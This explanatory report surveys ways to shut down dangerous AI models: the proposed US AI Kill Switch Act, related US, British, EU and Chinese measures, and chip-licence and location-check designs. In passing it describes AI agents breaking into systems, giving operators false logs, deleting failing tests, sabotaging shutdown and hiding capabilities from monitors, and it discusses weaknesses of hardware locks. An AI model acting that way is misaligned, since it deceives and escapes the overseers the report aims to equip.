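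The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm explains that these controls can apply inside the United States, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology there can count as an export. They can also cover indirect access, such as when a company's sales software sends a foreign employee's request to the model.

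An export order does not require the model to stop running. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to check users' nationality in real time. An export order would therefore be poorly suited to stopping a model that endangers people while only US staff are using it.

When companies refuse to act, a federal judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so, sometimes before hearing from the other side, but only if someone brings a case. Such an order usually lasts up to 14 days. If an agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, but it would need to know who was running the agent. In the Brown report's example, the agent gives its own operator false logs, so the hospital might spend weeks finding out whom to sue.

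Emergency powers are the least certain option. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, but no president has used that power against the internet. The emergency electricity orders of 2026 are not a precedent for a shutdown, because they left the data centres' computers running.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

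Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), power over the largest AI companies.

The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. At $2 per GPU-hour, that buys 50 million hours, or about seven months on 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take nearly three years to reach the threshold at that price. V3's main training run took under two months, so DeepSeek-R1 is almost certainly exempt. As computing gets cheaper, developers will be able to train larger models for $100 million, although the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year.

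A company falls under the bill if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that includes one.
- It offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition is ambiguous because the $500 million could mean revenue from a single model or from all of a company's large models together. If it must come from a single model, a new model would be exempt until at least the January after its release, and it may be most likely to surprise people during that period. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so that model earned nothing in 2025. If revenue from all large models counts, the leading developers would be covered immediately. The Secretary could settle this when updating the definitions.

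Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to:

1. stop inference
2. end users' access
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
4. shut the system down.

Lieu's office says the bill also requires the ability to throttle a system, or slow it down. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, throttling appears only in a list of measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the detailed rules. The list also includes disabling one capability and moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

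The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. A complete shutdown also involves preventing automatic restarts, revoking agents' credentials and finding every saved version of the model. The Secretary's rules could require all of this, but if they are loosely written, a company could comply with a switch that only blocks users.

Another provision weakens the requirement considerably. The bill does not treat a failure to comply as a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a software fault might therefore escape a penalty. Regular tests would reveal such faults earlier, but the bill doesn't explicitly require them.

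### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first. Any of these events would qualify:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
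- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last category includes a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights or changes its safety restrictions. Only the second category requires anyone to suffer harm, so the Secretary could sometimes act before anyone is hurt. But an incident must already have happened, and a warning that a model could be dangerous would not be enough.

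The order would have to be proportionate and could require any of the four actions. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The bill sets no deadline for preserving, notifying and confirming beyond "as soon as practicable", and no expiry date for orders.

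A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Unless the court intervened, a mistaken order could remain in force for a week before the company got an answer.

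Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The larger fine would be severe for a company that only just meets the revenue condition, since it earns an average of $1.4 million a day from its models. For a company that earns $7.3 billion a year, the maximum daily fine would equal a day's revenue. The Secretary could impose these fines only after notice and a chance for a hearing, and the government would still need a court to force immediate compliance.

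### Testing the Act on three situations

The bill best fits a model that a company offers to the public from its own servers. The company would be easy to identify by its revenue, would have to keep the switch ready, and could carry out a shutdown order. The bill could also cover a cloud company that sells access to such models, if the company earned enough from them.

The emergency power in Lieu's bill would probably not have applied to Fable 5 in June, because none of the four kinds of incident had clearly occurred, although Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. Lieu's office nevertheless presents the bill as a response to that episode and considers the use of export law there awkward. If officials had been able to show an incident, they could have ordered Anthropic to suspend only certain accounts or patterns of use, and everyone else could have kept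 using the model.

The bill applies less clearly to an internal model under test. The break-in at Hugging Face began during OpenAI's hacking tests, and the bill excludes events that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left that environment. OpenAI could point out that the bill does not define "other structured testing" and that the test was still running.

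The bill also applies only to companies that offer "such technology" to others. If this condition applies to each model separately, the unreleased research model behind most of the July activity was exempt. If offering any large model is enough, the duty to maintain a switch could also cover OpenAI's internal models.

Even on the broader reading, the government might have learned of the incident too late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after OpenAI shut down the last version it had missed. The bill also doesn't mention stopping training, which OpenAI did on 25 July.

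The bill would do little to shut down a copy run by someone other than the developer. The Secretary could order a covered company to act, but a thief or a mid-sized firm with licensed weights would not meet the revenue condition. The developer might meet it but have no access to the copy. The bill does not make clear whether the developer's duty applies to a model on a customer's servers, and it has no exception for military copies. If it required developers to keep control of licensed copies, Anthropic would need a remote switch into Pentagon networks, which it told a court it does not have.

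Lieu has accepted that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The text leaves some room for exceptions, because a large company that hosted an expensive open-weight model could meet all the conditions, and the Secretary must consider how developers make weights available when updating the definitions. But an order to that company would not apply to copies others had already downloaded.

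### Other US proposals

Several other proposals overlap with the Act, including Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean. Feldgoise and colleagues list both among recent proposals to require AI kill switches, and note that only some of the proposals would also let officials order their use. A company required to have a switch still decides whether to use it, unless the law gives that decision to someone else.

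| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Require a switch and let the Homeland Security Secretary order its use | In a House committee on 15 September |
| Senate bill 5417 | Require a kill switch | Still a proposal on 12 November |
| Representative Kean's bill | Require a kill switch | Still a proposal on 12 November |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Create a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models | Draft in September |
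| House audit bill | Require independent security audits of the most powerful models | Proposed in July |
| California executive order | Ask for recommendations on a switch and independent verifiers | In effect since 18 September |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. A power to block a release might have suited the dispute over Fable 5 better than the Act, especially if officials had used it before launch. It would be less useful against a model that a company was testing internally.

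A bipartisan group of six House members proposed the audit bill. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Auditors could check whether a company's switch works before anyone needs it, but an audit can't stop a running model.

Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in mid-September, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that the chance of action before the November elections was essentially gone. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

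In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million in computing to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Its definition of a shutdown included training and any modified versions under the developer's control, so it covered internal models more clearly than the Act does. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 revives parts of the bill.

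The new order is much weaker than the vetoed bill. It asks experts to consider a switch but doesn't require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that the order also directs the state's Government Operations Agency to implement recent AI oversight laws faster.

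On 23 September, Newsom named four advisers: the former White House technology officials Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson, and the professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich. The proposals before them include placing independent experts inside AI companies to verify safety work, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). Such experts might notice a problem like the one at OpenAI sooner than a federal agency waiting for a report. They could also demand a shutdown only if the state gave them that power.

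### Britain, the European Union and China

In May 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to Britain's Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off AI models and data centres in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly. Several other MPs and the campaign group ControlAI supported it. Because the amendment covers data centres, the government could use it to shut down a copy of a model that the developer does not control, as long as the hardware was in Britain.

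The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The title is quoted from an argument that a British switch would not stop systems built in the United States. This is a good objection if the aim is to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, but a weaker one if the aim is to stop an agent running on a server in London.

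In late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would pursue it through its 2027 G20 presidency. Such an agreement could help shut down copies of a model abroad if it required governments to act on one another's requests, but a general commitment to human control would not establish who must switch off a particular server.

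The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already imposes a limited duty of this kind. It requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and critical infrastructure, but a general-purpose model is not high-risk simply because it is powerful. The European Commission has a separate power to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. This power covers models placed on the market, so it is a poor fit for a model that a developer only uses internally.

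China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require providers to promptly stop generating illegal content when they find it, and to limit or suspend service to users who break the law. Providers therefore need some ability to cut off users and outputs. But the rules are mainly about content, and they do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China.

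### The dispute over who decides

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act want the government to have clear authority before a crisis. Otherwise, officials may spend the first hours looking for a law they can use, as the choice of export controls in June suggests. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll asked about capability, so it is weaker evidence that voters support letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

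Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that a reliable switch would also help developers, because customers would trust AI agents with more important work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested mandatory kill switches. A legal requirement would remove one commercial obstacle, because a company that built and tested a switch would know that its largest competitors had to bear the same cost.

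Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that the policy is based on science fiction and could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A switch does create a new target, because a hacker who controlled it could disable a service that hospitals use. The Act limits this danger somewhat by leaving the switch with the company, which would receive an order from the government. A hacker would have to break into the company or forge a convincing order.

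The August ruling that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic suggests that a government could also misuse the power. Under the Act, the same administration could order a critic's model offline. The Secretary would have to consult two other officials but would not need their agreement, and the president appoints all three. The required report to Congress and the company's right to go to court are stronger safeguards, but both come after the shutdown.

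In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Klaassen and Frazier call it dangerously unclear who would use a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The Act is clear about who would use it. It is much less clear about when its use would be justified, because its definition of loss of control requires only that a system pursue an unintended goal, however minor. Colgan and colleagues instead use a definition from RAND, in which human oversight fails and the consequences could be catastrophic.

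Taken literally, that could include a programming agent that deletes a failing test when its user wanted it to fix the fault. If a company's agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and one in a million went wrong this way, the company would have 100 incidents to report every day. Officials would probably ignore nearly all of them. But a definition that includes so many harmless errors gives officials wide freedom to choose when to act, and makes it harder for a court to find that they chose wrongly.

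A narrower definition also has a drawback, because people will have to decide with incomplete information, as Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, points out to Hall. If the law required proof that a catastrophe was likely, a deceptive system could gain time by making the evidence look uncertain. Officials could reduce the harm from false alarms by starting with less drastic measures, such as slowing the model down or suspending a few accounts while they investigated.

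The harm from a false alarm also depends on the customers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of how businesses that rely on a model would keep operating. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every tool that uses a frontier model, including those that switch to the newest version automatically, and to check whether a replacement would meet their legal and contractual obligations. Under the Act, the Secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The emergency provision does not repeat that requirement, though an emergency order would have to be proportionate.

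One compromise would let the Secretary order a shutdown immediately but make the order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. Officials could act before they had complete evidence, and a company would not face an indefinite order while it waited for a hearing. The judge would need technical advice at short notice, and the government would have to show what it had learned since the shutdown.

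Settling who may order a shutdown would still leave practical problems. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should stop a system and neglecting how to do it. The Act's compliance checks partly address this for models on a company's own servers. The Secretary would also have clear authority to order the company to shut down other copies, but the company could not do so.

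## Building shutdown into the chips

A chip that needs regular permission to keep working would let an authority stop a model without help from the developer or the hardware's owner. The authority wouldn't need to know where the chip is, because the chip stops when its permission runs out. Engineers have published several designs and tested parts of the idea on small hardware, but the large AI chips on sale in late 2026 don't need a government's permission to run.

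### How a chip licence works

The permission is a licence, a short digital message that the authority signs with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. The chip contains the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the process:

1. A security circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
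2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a fixed amount to a stored allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks a part of the chip that calculations depend on.

The random number prevents anyone from using the same licence twice. An authority could also give licences an expiry date, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner can't turn back.

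Petrie prefers a licence to an off command because no signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. After a power cut, a model therefore couldn't restart until the authority issued new licences.

How quickly refusing to renew licences stops the chips depends on how long the licences last. If they last a week and expire on different days, a refusal takes three and a half days to stop the average chip and a week to stop the last one. A model split across eight such chips would stop after about 19 hours on average, because it needs all eight. Shorter licences would work faster, but Petrie recommends a period of days so that a network failure doesn't stop chips by accident.

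When a chip's licence lapses, the weights remain on the site's drives, so somebody could load them onto other chips. The lapse also stops everything else running on the chip, including other customers' work. Petrie suggests that later designs could allow only particular weights or approved tasks.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences that let a chip do a fixed amount of arithmetic before it stops or slows down severely. Such a quota could restrict training, which uses chips heavily, but one person using DeepSeek-R1 needs far less arithmetic. The model does about 74 billion operations per token, two for each active weight, so producing 20 tokens a second takes about one twelve-thousandth of the peak capacity of nine H100s. A quota that prevented this would have to be close to zero, so the authority would have to refuse the licence altogether to stop a single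 copy.

### From the 2024 proposal to prototypes

The best-known proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It would put a security module in every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, is up to date. Where the rules require it, the module would also check for a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, it would block the chip from operating.

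CNAS points out that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the necessary features. iPhones use them to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But manufacturers don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make them that secure. In the meantime, they could add an early form of licence through a firmware update, then build chips that show permanent signs of tampering, which inspectors could look for.

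Petrie's later design puts thousands of separate security circuits on each chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the normal circuits around them. Each security circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use only about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

The design's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but R1 can run on nine H100s. An unlocking method that is too slow and expensive for 10,000 chips might still be practical for nine.

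*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests open-source hardware for international agreements, since rival countries may not trust any one organisation to inspect their AI programmes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists strong protection against tampering as an open challenge.

Tests so far have been small. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to CNAS (2024).

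*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) tested a lock on a small reconfigurable chip running a language model. A separate circuit board approves each calculation job, and a gate in the hardware lets the job start only if the approval is genuine and unused. In the tests, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that were altered or copied from earlier jobs. It added about 10 microseconds per job, or roughly 2 milliseconds for the 210 jobs in one pass through the model.

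WADJET approves individual jobs and has no expiring licence, but an authority could stop the accelerator by refusing to approve new jobs. The prototype is good evidence that a hardware gate can resist faulty or hostile software, but El-Hadedy did not test physical attacks, so whether it can resist an owner who tampers with the chip is unknown.

### Checking location by timing signals

An authority can estimate where a chip is by measuring how long it takes to answer a message. A server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

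greatest distance ≈ round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A reply after 2 milliseconds means the chip is within about 200 km of the server. A late reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network may be slow. The method therefore needs landmark servers close to the places where chips are supposed to be.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares this method with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. It concludes that a central system of timing checks would work best, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The cost would be manageable, but CSET warns of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough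 to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but perhaps not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the water.

Location checks could give investigators a list of chips that have moved or stopped responding, which sales records don't provide. The checks don't show which model a chip is running, and they can't stop the model. If the checks were combined with licences, the authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that failed its check.

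In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat adding location features to chip firmware as a well-defined technical problem. They consider it much harder to enforce export controls and to verify that owners have taken old chips out of use.

### What a halt would require

Chip licences and location checks are only part of what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in July 2025, lists 35 measures. They cover the location, manufacture and use of chips, as well as oversight of developers, the spread of models, and research.

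MIRI rated 15 of the measures as highly ready, meaning that no technological hurdles remained. It rated 12 as medium, meaning that they needed significant work, and the other eight as low, meaning that they lacked even working prototypes. The table lists the measures that matter most for stopping a running model.

| Measure | MIRI's rating, July 2025 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments | High | Sellers keep records, but smuggled and resold chips may be missing |
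| Chips that can prove their location | Low | NVIDIA's location software covers over 100,000 GPUs |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High | NVIDIA plans on-site checks of some overseas customers |
| Control use at the data centre | High | Owners can switch servers off, and researchers have tested a traffic monitor on four GPUs |
| Chips that enforce rules on their own use | Low | Published designs and small prototypes |
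| Control consumer hardware | Low | Four linked Macs can run a trillion-weight model without any such control |
| Protect model weights | Medium | Anthropic limits outgoing traffic |
| Limit the release of open models | High | Developers still publish their largest models |

A measure can have a high rating even if no one has adopted it. Governments could restrict open releases without new technology, but Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The low rating for location tracking is partly out of date, although MIRI had in mind secure hardware features, which are harder to build than monitoring software.

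An appendix covers emergencies, in which authorities need to stop an AI system quickly. It lists four kinds of measure:

- Find the hardware that the system is running on, for example from its internet address or by recognising text it has written.
- Slow its spread by checking the identity of customers at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms, and by asking the public not to cooperate with it.
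- Prepare last-resort measures, such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid.
- Build automatic safeguards into systems such as stock markets and power grids, so that one failure doesn't cause others.

Parts of this list already exist. Cloud companies keep customer records, and stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall sharply. Finding every copy is still the weak point. Chip licences would help because they can stop a copy that nobody has found, but only if it runs on locked chips.

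### The chips already sold

A lock in new chips does nothing to the chips that people already own. Suppose that every new chip has a lock from a certain date, that the world's stock doubles each year, and that nobody retires an old chip. After *t* years, the unlocked share is

unlocked share = 1 ÷ 2^t

Half the stock then has a lock after one year, three quarters after two, and seven eighths after three. Faster growth would raise the locked share sooner. The table's second column uses a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, which Petrie cites, that the computing power of NVIDIA's chips was doubling every ten months. The third uses a forecast, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cites, that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years.

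| Time after the locks begin | Stock doubles every year | Doubles every ten months | Grows tenfold in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% locked | 56% | 68% |
| 2 years | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 years | 87.5% | 92% | 97% |

These percentages help in judging how much locks would restrict the largest training runs and services, which need a large share of the newest chips. They are of little use for judging how much locks would restrict a single model, because the number of unlocked chips is the same in every column.

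NVIDIA had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, enough to hold roughly 875,000 copies of R1 at 4 bits. If owners retired a tenth of them each year, about 640,000 copies would still fit after three years. Even if only one chip in a thousand were left, those 7,000 chips could hold 875 copies. A regulator would have to collect or destroy nearly all the old chips to prevent anyone from running such a model.

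Unlocked chips will keep accumulating until locked ones go on sale. If companies needed 18 months to four years to develop the locks and the unlocked stock doubled every year, it would grow to about three to 16 times today's size in that time. The old chips could also become more dangerous, because developers keep fitting the abilities of large models into smaller ones.

A firmware update could add a weaker lock to some existing chips, but owners would have to install it. The people an authority most wants to stop are the least likely to install it.

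### Objections to a built-in switch

The private key would be an extremely valuable target, because a thief could use it to issue unlimited licences and so remove the lock from every chip that accepts the key. In Petrie's design, the matching public key is part of the circuit, so the authority couldn't change it on chips already sold. If someone destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would stop working permanently once their allowances ran out.

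Petrie's answer is to require several independent parties to sign each licence, use different keys for different batches of chips, and keep backups in several places. Joint signing would also make it harder for one government to shut down a critic or a rival's economy. But it creates a problem in an emergency, when the authority must be able to withhold licences even if one of the parties objects.

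NVIDIA opposed built-in kill switches in a public statement in August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators had questioned it about alleged back doors in its H20 chip. The company said that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches, and that such switches would help hackers and damage trust in US technology. It also rejected the comparison with features that let people wipe a lost phone, arguing that the phone's owner controls those.

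CNAS (2024) points to Apple's Secure Enclave as a better precedent. This security module allows only legitimate system software to run and helps deter theft. But it protects the customer, while a chip licence would give somebody else power over the customer's hardware.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that even location checks could harm trust in US technology. CSIS also criticised a draft US law for not specifying what would happen if users sent false location data. Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety reply that timing checks protect privacy and would let US companies export more chips, because officials would worry less about smuggling. This is a reasonable defence of location checks, but it doesn't address the fear of a foreign hospital or army that it would lose its computers if another country withheld a licence.

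Foreign buyers could turn to manufacturers outside the scheme. CNAS argues that only a few allied countries would need to cooperate, because they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. However, China's Huawei would probably stay out. If the world's stock grew from 20 million to 40 million H100-equivalents in a year and only 5 percent of the new chips lacked locks, that would add a million unlocked H100-equivalents.

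Locks could also fail during normal use. Suppose each of 10,000 security circuits on a chip had a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly blocking its part of the chip. The chip would then have about a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and a server with eight such chips about 8 percent. Using thousands of circuits makes the lock harder to remove but creates more places where a fault can occur. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other parts of a chip.

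### NVIDIA's location software and US law in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced stricter checks on how customers use its technology. It will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the US to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). NVIDIA will also send inspectors to some sites (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

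The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, under 2 percent of the Hopper and Blackwell GPUs NVIDIA had shipped by October 2025. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

The main proposal in Congress on chip tracking is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The version it approved would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to help detect illegally diverted chips, and could be a timing check or a periodic audit.

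Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that periodic audits might give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive, and that a year is too long to wait. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements.

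Congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed approved the plan on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text released on 8 December includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House had not yet voted on the defence bill.

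This kind of tracking is meant to catch smugglers. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act covers exported chips, so it would not have applied to a model running on servers in the United States. It also doesn't require any chip to stop working when a licence expires.
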